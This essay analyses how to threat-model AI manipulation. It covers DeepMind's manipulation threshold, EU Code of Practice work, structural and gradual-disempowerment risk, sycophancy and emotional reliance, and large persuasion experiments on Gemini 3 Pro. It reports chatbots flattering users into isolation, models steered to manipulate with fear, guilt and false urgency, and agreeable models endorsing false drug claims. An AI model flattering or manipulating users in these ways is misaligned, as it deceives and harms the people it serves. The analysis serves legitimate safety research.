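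Many of the depositors who join the run on the bank will never have talked to the chatbot. They will hear about the danger from a relative, see a queue outside a branch, or read a newspaper story about it. How far the panic spreads depends on these people, on the editor who decides whether to print the story, and on whether the state insures deposits. Changed beliefs do not turn into damage at a fixed rate, so if the speculator persuades a tenth more people, that might make no difference, or it might be just enough to start the run. A computer worm also spreads beyond the machines its maker chose, but it spreads through software flaws that engineers can reproduce in a laboratory.

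Google DeepMind's threshold leaves out much of this indirect influence because it covers only changes in belief and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". A depositor who reads an article that the speculator generated and posted online has not interacted with the model, and neither has the friend she forwards it to. The restriction makes testing easier, but it excludes most of the people who would damage the bank.

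The effect also depends on the audience. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that changes in what people think and do vary "heavily by topic, culture and context". El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of the message among the factors that affect how easily someone is persuaded. They add that manipulating political beliefs may be particularly difficult, but more harmful if it succeeds. If so, a test on a subject people care little about could overstate how easily a model would persuade them on a subject with serious consequences.

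Cyberattacks depend on their targets too, but a tester can build a realistic copy of a network, with the same software and security controls, and let the model attack it. Nobody can build a similar copy of a bank's depositors to test how they would respond to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues came as close as anyone reasonably could by running their studies in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, but an assessor would still have to guess how Brazilian pensioners would behave in a week when another bank had just failed.

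Other people work against the speculator. The bank publishes its accounts, the regulator guarantees deposits, and a journalist finds out who is behind the chatbot. Google DeepMind counts on such responses. It argues against very costly security for manipulative models partly because the harm would develop more slowly and partly because of "the viability of social defenses against large-scale misuse". But it does not say which defences it means or how quickly they would work.

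The company makes a similar argument about cyberattacks, where it expects automated defence and social adaptation to help. However, an assessor can usually tell what a defensive measure does against a cyberattack. When a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it on machines that have installed the fix. But when a bank announces that its customers have nothing to worry about, some will calm down and others will start to worry, so the assessor may not even know whether the announcement reduces the harm.

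Past cases are less helpful for studying manipulation than for studying cyberattacks, but the difference is smaller than it may seem. Many of the cyberattacks that Google DeepMind studied must have happened before AI could contribute much, so they don't isolate AI's contribution either. They show what the attacks required without AI and what damage followed. The company has to forecast AI's contribution, and can then check the forecast by testing its models.

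An assessor could do half of this for manipulation. Influence campaigns have staff and budgets, so someone could estimate what it costs to create false accounts, write the posts and answer replies, and how much of that work a model could take over. It is harder to find out what the campaign achieved. In a ransomware attack, it is clear that the attack caused the files to be encrypted. After a run on a bank, investigators might recover every conversation with the speculator's chatbot and still not know which depositors would have withdrawn their money anyway.

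### The EU's attempt to make scenarios concrete

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to write scenarios despite these difficulties. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must work out how each systemic risk they identify, including manipulation, could appear in the real world. The Code gives them little help. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomes the mention of democratic processes under manipulation but objects that the wording "lacks actionable clarity". The organisation wanted the Code to name concrete threats to elections, such as attempts to stop people from voting.

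The signatories discuss how to apply the Code in a Signatory Taskforce. The European Commission's AI Office chairs it, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Taskforce took up manipulation at its third meeting, in March 2026. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that participants discussed how to define realistic scenarios in which a model might manipulate people through chatbots, applications or widely circulated AI-generated content. Developers would then simulate those conditions in their tests.

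Sorting scenarios by how people are exposed to the AI would be a good place to start, because exposure determines what a developer can test and who will have the evidence afterwards. A worried depositor might ask a general-purpose chatbot whether her bank is safe. The chatbot's developer can run experiments on such conversations and may be able to examine real ones later. If she instead uses a budgeting app that another company has built on the model, that company knows how it has instructed the model, but the developer may not. If she reads an AI-generated article that a friend has sent her, probably nobody has a record of who else read it or what they did next. These categories also cover cases where nobody intends harm, which a threat model that begins with an attacker leaves out.

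For the bank, this would settle how the model reaches depositors, but not how many of them withdraw their money or how many others follow. There is also little sign of progress since March. CADE's article *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* covers the fourth meeting, on 17 July, where the safety discussion turned to monitoring models after release and to companies that relax their safeguards because competitors have done so. The article mentions no manipulation scenarios.

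The AI Office has also put out a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter, with separate contracts for five kinds of risk, including manipulation. Each contract involves workshops to model the risk, new tools for evaluating it and continuing monitoring. The non-profit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it would also work on the manipulation contract, as a subcontractor testing models adversarially. The EU is thus commissioning much the same work for manipulation as for biological weapons. The workshops will produce scenarios, but they can't supply data on how depositors or voters respond to a model.

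The March meeting also dealt with forecasts of when AI systems might reach capabilities that pose systemic risks. CADE reports that participants considered combining the estimates of different companies into a view for the whole industry, and updating it regularly. Pooling helps when companies make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. It does nothing about a mistake they all make. If the companies' individual errors are independent and about the same size, then:

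typical error of the pooled forecast = √(shared error² + individual error² ÷ number of companies)

Suppose companies' forecasts contain a shared error and an independent error, each typically two years. One company's forecast will then be off by about 2.8 years and the average of ten by about 2.1, and adding more companies will never bring the error below two. For cyberattacks, companies can at least forecast when a model will complete a simulated attack from start to finish. For manipulation, they would first have to agree on what level of ability is dangerous. If none of them knows how changed beliefs lead to severe harm, averaging their forecasts will not remove the resulting shared error.

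### Uncertainty in the weapons estimates

Google DeepMind describes its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios as "highly uncertain", because there is little historical and empirical data. It bases them on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and uses them mainly to gauge the rough scale of harm and decide which scenarios deserve most attention. It does not estimate how automating AI research would affect harm, because it considers those threat models too abstract, uncertain and novel. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to dismiss the manipulation model while accepting the models for weapons and AI research.

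Google DeepMind accepts that a model's test score can also be a poor proxy for real harm, especially where an attacker needs practical laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. It looked for evidence in a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which let some novices use language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, for physical laboratory work and limited others to the internet. Google DeepMind had only preliminary results from the trial, and these were for an older model than the one it was assessing.

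A biological attack still differs from manipulation because the attacker has to complete certain steps, such as producing the agent before releasing it. If a model gives no real help with a step like that, a developer can conclude that it adds little risk without knowing how many people an attack would kill. The model barely changes the attacker's chance of success, so even a very poor estimate of the loss does not alter the conclusion much.

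Google DeepMind reasoned in roughly this way about Gemini 3 Pro. Its experts went through each scenario stage by stage and compared the model's answers with what an attacker could find on the internet. They found that the model mostly saved time and that its answers lacked the detail an attacker with low to medium resources would need. The company could reach that judgement without a reliable estimate of deaths.

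With manipulation, models already have some effect. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro shifted people's beliefs and behaviour more than written material did. Whether such an effect is large enough to cause severe harm depends on the later links in the path, which nobody has specified. The manipulator can also often do without any single step. If depositors ignore the speculator's chatbot, he can try a forged news story.

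Some manipulation does depend on persuading a particular person. A fraudster may need to convince the one employee who can approve a large payment, and a spy may need a particular engineer to reveal a password. Developers could estimate the cost of each stage of these attacks and test it now, much as they do for cyberattacks. They would learn something about how dangerous a persuasive model is to an organisation, but very little about what it could do to a country.

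## Treating harms that build up without an attacker

An assessor can describe the speculator who starts a bank run, but some harms build up without an attacker to describe. In a hypothetical case, a widower tells a chatbot every evening that his daughter neglects him. The chatbot sympathises and agrees, because users tend to rate agreeable answers highly and its developer trained it on their ratings. After six months he stops taking her calls, which neither he nor the developer wanted.

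Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold does not cover the widower, although its wording about changed beliefs and behaviour might if read alone. The company counts manipulation as misuse, which requires a threat actor, and several of the safeguards it lists, such as account moderation and user verification, are ways of catching bad users.

The definition also affects which evidence counts. When Google DeepMind decides whether to accept the risk from a model that can automate AI research, it considers the model's propensities, meaning how the model tends to behave, but it does not list them among the considerations for misuse. Yet a chatbot that agrees too readily has a bad tendency and may have no dangerous skill. The company mentions "structural risks" only as something that automated AI research could make worse. It sets lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm only for CBRN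 threats and for AI research and misalignment, so the lesser harms of manipulation fall to Google's wider responsibility practices. Dividing the work by severity is sensible, but a harm can be severe even if nobody intends it.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noticed that analysts were sorting nearly all AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to take a structural perspective, looking further back at how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology in turn.

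The European railway system before the First World War may have contributed to harm without an attacker. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped turn a crisis into a general war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

Their other main example is the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

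Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would fall much if one person or company behaved differently. For the widower, that depends on how users respond when a developer makes its chatbot less agreeable. If he keeps using it and starts to hear his daughter's side, the fault was the developer's and the change fixed it. If he moves to a rival that still agrees with him, and enough others do the same that the developer reverses the change, the problem lies in the market. Companies could gather evidence on this by counting the users who leave after such a change.

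Structural risk is a difficult category to use because almost every harm has some structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. The Uber crash, for example, would fit both this category and accidents. The label can also excuse people. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. If a developer knows that flattery harms some users and sells it anyway because rivals do, it is negligent despite the competitive pressure.

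Structure is therefore more useful as an extra question in a threat model than as a separate class of harm. After describing what its own model might do, a developer can ask which pressures would bring the harm back if it were the only developer behaving well.

### Small harms that weaken a society

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asks whether harms that look minor one at a time could together cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, such a catastrophe happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligent system pursues its goal at humanity's expense. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems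 trivial.

She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have worsened together for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and after years of deepfakes and targeted disinformation, people are too divided to restore order.

In this story, manipulation makes the cyberattack more damaging rather than starting the collapse. An assessor who studies each threat separately will miss this effect, but an ordinary threat model for cyberattacks could include it, because the loss from each successful attack depends on the society it hits. Suppose a blackout costs $50 billion where people follow emergency instructions, but $80 billion where a third of them think the instructions are a trick. Manipulation then adds $30 billion to the cost of every such blackout, even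 if the people who spread the disinformation had never heard of the attackers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies notice trouble, argue about it and organise against it, whereas in Kasirzadeh's story they slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and proposes that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as the damage mounts. But she does not show that it must. A simple model makes the disagreement clearer:

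damage next year = damage this year × (1 − share repaired) + new damage

If 10 units of new damage occur each year and people repair half of the accumulated damage annually, the total settles at 20 units. If they repair only a tenth, it climbs towards 100. Kasirzadeh's argument requires the repaired share to fall as damage accumulates, while Jedlička's objection implies that alarm could raise it. Researchers could look for evidence by measuring how long societies take to recover from successive shocks of similar size, for example how long trust in official information takes to return after a false rumour. Progressively slower recoveries would support Kasirzadeh. However, Jedlička does not assume that resistance will be peaceful, and he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

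Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to predict, and replies that the complexity is realistic and helps people decide what to monitor. That is a good reason to monitor recovery and trust, but a hypothesis can be realistic without being predictive. She does not settle how to set the critical thresholds at which small disruptions become dangerous, and without those thresholds a developer cannot tell how much one more persuasive model adds to the risk.

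### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that governments look after their citizens partly because they depend on their work and taxes. If AI does most of the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. AI may also give that state unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise and resist. All of this could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

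An assessor can map how a harm develops even when there is no attacker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which capable AI spreads through the economy, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. It labels the intent "unintentional" and describes the risk as having no single agent or defining event. But much of the remedy it proposes comes later in the pathway, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs, and a developer can do little of this by testing a model before release.

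Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of the mechanism, since their governments also depend less on taxing their citizens' work. If governments generally became less accountable as oil revenue grew, that would support it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can withstand the pressure. The comparison is imperfect because even an oil state needs soldiers, officials and engineers.

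The strongest objection, from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals people did not intend) or end with a few people holding power. Humans would still own capital after they stopped earning wages, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The leaders of powerful states and companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to act on the answer. The essay guesses that the disempowerment of all humans after technical alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

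This is a good argument against the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is less reassuring for the many people who would lose it to a few. The essay also suggests leaving much of the problem until later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. That depends on people recognising what is happening, and when the essay tries to strengthen the case for disempowerment, it describes how they might not. In this scenario, companies sell increasingly addictive AI systems that flatter their users. Customers care less about whether the systems are truthful, so companies invest less in truthfulness, and people treat warnings as attacks on their status.

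According to the essay, people whom AI exploits will do visibly badly, so others will copy those who are flourishing. This works when the damage is easy to see. The widower's neighbours might notice if he gambled away his house, but they may not notice that his daughter has stopped visiting, or connect her absence with his phone.

### Emotional reliance and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them regardless of the facts. Emotional reliance, as OpenAI uses the term, includes an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Each can make the other worse. Users return because the chatbot agrees with them, and the more time they spend with it, the less often they hear anyone disagree.

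CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how delusions can grow when chatbots encourage grandiose or paranoid ideas. Moen (2026), in *is it safe to talk to chatgpt about your mental health?*, mentions an "overly flattering or agreeable" model update that had to be withdrawn, and tests in which models went along with false claims about drugs every time. Moen also mentions that 92.7 percent of young users found chatbots' advice helpful. People can find wrong advice helpful, but the figure suggests that the same conversations may also do good.

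The best-known figures on how many users are affected come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI appears to have published no newer rates, but its user base has grown since. The head of ChatGPT's consumer product put it at 1.2 billion people a week in November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). The last column of the table applies the 2025 rates to that total.

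| Possible sign | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | Share of messages | People a week, if the rate still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

For emotional attachment, the calculation is 1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000. Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would overstate the number of people. The share of messages for suicide also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

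A trial with a few hundred participants would miss an effect that touches one user in 667, yet in this user base the effect would reach as many people as live in a large city. That count depends on the rate, however, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. To find enough of the real cases, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms. Suppose that 0.05 percent of users are truly attached to the chatbot, and that the detection system catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would then flag about 0.145 percent of users, close to the published figure, but fewer than a third of those flagged would have the problem. OpenAI does not explain whether its estimates correct for false alarms.

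A weekly rate also doesn't show how long the problem lasts. If the same 1.8 million people show signs of attachment every week, they may need sustained help. If different people show signs each week, nearly 94 million would do so over a year, most of them briefly. Researchers studying cumulative harm need to know which case is closer to the truth.

Nor does the rate reveal how many of these people the chatbot harmed. Among 1.2 billion people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in any week, whatever software they use. Distressed people may also seek out chatbots. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on research in which almost half of the severely distressed adults who used generative AI turned to it for help. The quantity an assessor needs is a difference:

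people harmed = users × (rate with the chatbot − rate for the same people without it)

If 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning, and 0.14 percent of users would have shown them without ChatGPT, then the chatbot accounts for 120,000 of the 1.8 million cases. If the rate without it would have been 0.16 percent, the chatbot is preventing 120,000 cases. OpenAI's figures are compatible with both possibilities. Users could not become attached to ChatGPT if it didn't exist, but an assessor would still have to ask whether the attachment replaced friendships or relieved existing loneliness.

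The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research by OpenAI and MIT that analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also use chatbots more. A better test would randomly assign users to more or less agreeable versions of the same model and compare the groups months later. A company could avoid exposing anyone to extra flattery by making the chatbot less agreeable for half of them.

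OpenAI's categories cover acute signs, so they can miss slower changes in how people live. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state and found that roughly two to four in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), citing a New York Times report, describes an internal document that suggests about 15 percent of chats seek life advice and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the relationship advice can inflame emotions. The widower's conversations would belong to this group, though he might not appear in any row of the table.

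### Whether consumer protection and public health are enough

Many people would give responsibility for these harms to the institutions that already deal with dangerous products and widespread illness. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects whether or not anyone intended harm, and a product can be unsafe without threatening civilisation. Outside groups can also test a product and judge it unsafe without a definition of catastrophe. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, called the product an unacceptable risk in October 2026 after finding that it failed in five key areas.

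OpenAI's own results also show how little a capability threshold would help. In its automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 50 percent of the time, and the updated October version did so 97 percent of the time. OpenAI had mainly changed how the model responded to vulnerable people, so a threshold based on ability could have treated the two versions alike. The scores depend on OpenAI's own idea of a good answer, and clinicians who judged responses in the same project agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, but such a large gap between the versions is probably real. Stronger security for the model's weights would not help the widower either, since he uses the product as the company sells it.

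Consumer protection is also limited because it often relies on injured people to complain. The widower does not think he has been injured, and even if he did, he could hardly prove that the chatbot caused the quarrel. Public health can do better because it looks for effects across a population, as researchers did with smoking, but this may take years and requires data that the companies hold.

Some campaigners think there is no time for that. At a research conference in October 2026, Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, declared a "public health emergency", according to SmarterArticles. She added that not even the companies understood the psychological damage their products could cause. If she is right, nobody yet knows how large the emergency is, which is a better reason for research than for emergency powers.

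Kasirzadeh worries instead that when separate bodies each watch their own kind of harm, nobody may notice that the harms are weakening the same society. She proposes that these bodies share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system, while a central authority oversees the most advanced models. A health regulator could then treat emotional reliance as a health problem and still pass on evidence that it was making people easier to deceive in an emergency.

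Most of the work on emotional reliance therefore belongs with consumer protection and public health. The catastrophic-risk frameworks can still contribute a decision before release, which those institutions usually lack. A faulty car model injures people gradually, as the manufacturer sells more cars, but a chatbot update can reach a billion people within days. If the update makes the chatbot slightly more agreeable for everyone at once, researchers also have no unaffected users for comparison. A developer can reduce both problems by testing for sycophancy first and then releasing the update to a small, randomly chosen group. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, but it named no score at which it would hold a model back.

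## Measuring how well a model manipulates

A developer can test how often a chatbot tries to manipulate people (its propensity) or how well it succeeds (its efficacy). Propensity is easier to measure, because another AI model can count the attempts in the transcripts. But Akbulut and colleagues measured both in the same experiments on Gemini 3 Pro and found no simple link between the number of attempts and the number of minds changed, which suggests that measuring propensity alone is not enough.

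### Nine studies of one model

The researchers ran nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Participants first marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden instruction to win them over to one side.

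In about half of these conversations (the steered condition), the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the unsteered condition, they did not ask for manipulation and told the model not to invent information or deceive anyone. The unsteered model still had a side to argue for, so its behaviour does not show what a chatbot does when someone asks it for advice.

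Participants in the American finance study divided an imaginary $1,000 between a fund of large, established companies and a fund of young technology firms. They could then stake a $1 bonus on their mix. In the health studies, people chose between two supplements, a stronger and a gentler one, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. In the policy studies, they gave their view of a proposed reform and could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups, and debriefed everyone afterwards.

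Participants counted as switching sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the side that the model or the cards favoured. Those who already leaned that way counted as more convinced only if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Unsteered model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
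| Policy: more convinced | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: more convinced | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: more convinced | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The percentages of people who switched sides leave out those who already agreed with the model or the cards, since they had no side to switch to.

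### Why one score would mislead

Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who experience it divided by the number who do not. In finance, 327 people switched sides after talking to the steered model and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. For the flip cards, the odds were 153 to 282, or 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.4, although the share of people who switched was less than twice as high with the model (65%) as with the flip cards (35%).

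The steered model strengthened the views of 59 percent of people who already leaned its way in health, and 49 percent in finance. Yet its odds ratio for these people was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance, where 1 means no better than the cards. By this measure the model looks poor at manipulating people about health and very good at it in finance. The ratio was higher in finance because the finance cards strengthened the views of just 17 percent, far fewer than the health cards did.

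The researchers suggest that the health cards may have worked well because they appeared as reviews from a focus group, whereas the finance cards gave the views of analysts. If so, a developer could lower its model's manipulation score in finance by writing better cards. An odds ratio is still useful for comparing two models against the same cards, but not for determining which subject a model is most dangerous in.

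In the health study, the unsteered model strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive than people in the other studies did, and Akbulut and colleagues think its safety training on medical topics may have made it duller to talk to. If they are right, a low score in health partly reflects safeguards, which a determined user might remove, rather than a lack of ability.

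Changed opinions also translated unevenly into action. In finance, the steered model raised the share of people who staked their bonus by 10 percentage points, but it did not significantly raise the share who asked to see a financial adviser. In public policy, it raised the share who switched sides by 18 points and the share who signed a petition by 7, while donations rose by less than 3 points, which could be due to chance. With about 1,200 people in each condition, the policy studies could reliably detect only a rise in donations of nearly 4 points or more, so they may have missed a smaller effect.

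Indian participants also differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were less likely to become more convinced about health and policy, but more likely to sign a petition, give money or ask for advice. These comparisons pool people who talked to the model with those who read the cards, so part of the difference may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give money, regardless of who asks. The comparisons are a good reason not to assume that a British result holds worldwide, but they don't measure how much more dangerous the model would be in India.

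If a company averaged these results into one score, it would hide the information that a threat model needs. An assessor worried about investment fraud needs the finance result, preferably for the country where the fraudster operates, and should not be reassured because the model manipulates people poorly on health. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in each high-stakes area where people are likely to use it. That costs more, and it leaves the company to decide which of several results should trigger safeguards.

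### Fear, guilt and facts

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, sowing doubt about the user's perception, and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user. They counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked that their method worked. The steered model used at least one cue in 30.3 percent of its replies, and the unsteered model did so in 8.8 percent.

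The extra manipulation had very little effect. In public policy, the steered and unsteered models did about equally well on all four outcomes, with no statistically significant differences. Across all three subjects, steering made a significant difference in 3 of 12 comparisons. Two of those were in health, where the unsteered model had done unusually badly.

Some cues may even backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. A model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning the model one cue at a time.

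Other large experiments suggest that AI models persuade people largely by presenting facts. According to a review by Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) found that the richness of a model's factual content mattered more to persuasion than personalisation or model size. In experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) found that AI models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The review by Akbulut and colleagues also mentions findings that AI models can be more persuasive than political consultants and people whom researchers paid to persuade.

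This is a problem for a developer that hopes to control manipulation by training its models not to frighten or shame anyone. The best chatbot for starting a bank run might calmly describe the losses in the bank's published accounts and leave out the government's guarantee of deposits. It could also invent a loss. The researchers define deception as a form of manipulation, but their eight cues do not include plain false statements of fact, so a chatbot that lied politely could be recorded as using none of the cues. Checking a model's factual claims would catch the invented loss but not the omitted guarantee.

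The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. The two teams defined personalisation differently. Neither finding settles the case of the widower, who has told his chatbot about his daughter every evening for six months, because a message written from a personality profile is a poor proxy for one that draws on such a history.

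How long the effect lasts also matters. Akbulut and colleagues recorded people's final opinions straight after the conversation. A brief effect is enough for a bank run, because a depositor who panics at lunchtime and calms down by evening may already have emptied her account. But a voter persuaded in September has to stay persuaded until November for it to change her vote. For harms that depend on a lasting effect, testers need to ask the same people again weeks later, and a developer that skips this step may overestimate the danger.

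### Who decides what counts as manipulative

An AI model counted the cues, and it was more reliable when they were obvious. It was right 95 percent of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled. On a harder set, built from replies that an earlier version of the same model had flagged, its accuracy fell to 57 percent when compared with the verdicts of two human raters.

Human raters also had trouble with the hard cases. On a small sample of these, the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Agreement between the experts and the AI judge was 0.15, and between the experts and ordinary raters it was slightly below zero. A professor of psychology and a member of the public may well disagree about whether "think of what this policy would do to your children" is an appeal to fear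 or a fair point.

Cue counts can be useful even when the concept of manipulation is blurred. If the same judge reads the transcripts of two models and makes similar mistakes with both, the comparison between them can still be sound. The absolute figure is more doubtful, because a rate of 8.8 percent of replies would mean something different if another group of people had decided what counts as manipulation.

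The figure also changes with the user. Akbulut and colleagues repeated the policy conversations with AI models playing the participants, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. The steered model used cues in 64.5 percent of its replies and the unsteered model in 22.3 percent, more than twice the rates with real people. When the researchers asked the model only to help the simulated user reach a decision, the rate was 1.9 percent. That last condition is the closest to ordinary use, and its low rate suggests that most of the manipulation came from giving the model a side to argue for, as advertisers and campaigners who build chatbots on such a model would do.

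### What the Gemini 3 Pro release test could have missed

The nine studies were far larger than the test Google DeepMind relied on when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. For that test, it recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom and asked them about public issues. Of these, 189 read flip cards and 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The company found that both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more effective than the cards on most measures. It found no significant difference between the two models, and neither came near the alert threshold.

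The finding of no significant difference is only as informative as the test was sensitive. In simplified form:

smallest gain a test will usually detect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of people whom the older model persuades and n is the number of people who talk to each model. The 2.8 comes from the usual standards of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain. Google DeepMind does not state how it divided the 421 people between the models. An even split would give each about 210. If the older model persuaded 30 percent of its group, the test could reliably detect only a gain of about 12.5 points or more, so the newer model would have to persuade more than 42 percent.

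The test is even less sensitive for the belief measures, because only people who start on the opposite side can switch, and they made up a little under half of the participants in the larger policy studies. With about 105 people per model, the smallest gain the test would usually detect rises to about 18 points, which was the steered model's entire advantage over the flip cards in those studies. A release test of this size would fail to detect a gain half as large about seven times in ten.

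Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) are researchers at FAR.AI, the non-profit that is also working on the EU's manipulation contract. Their paper, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, points out that the estimated odds of switching sides more than doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but with error bars that spanned almost the whole chart. They conclude that the newer model is probably more persuasive, but that Google DeepMind tested too few people to show this.

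They are right that the sample is too small. If the older model persuaded 30 percent, doubling the odds would take the newer one to 46 percent, and a test this small could easily fail to confirm that 16-point gain. Their conclusion about the model is less secure, because small tests can also produce large apparent gains by luck, and anyone who picks the most striking of several measures is likely to pick a lucky one. The newer model may well be more persuasive, but the true gain is probably smaller than the chart shows.

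A more sensitive test would not cost much. To detect a 5-point gain over an older model that persuades about half of the people who initially disagree with it, a company would need roughly 1,600 such people per model, which means recruiting about 3,200. At $10 each, comparing two models would cost about $64,000, a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models. Google DeepMind's own researchers recruited 10,000 people. The company would have to pay again for each further subject and country, but lack of money is still a weak reason to run an insensitive test.

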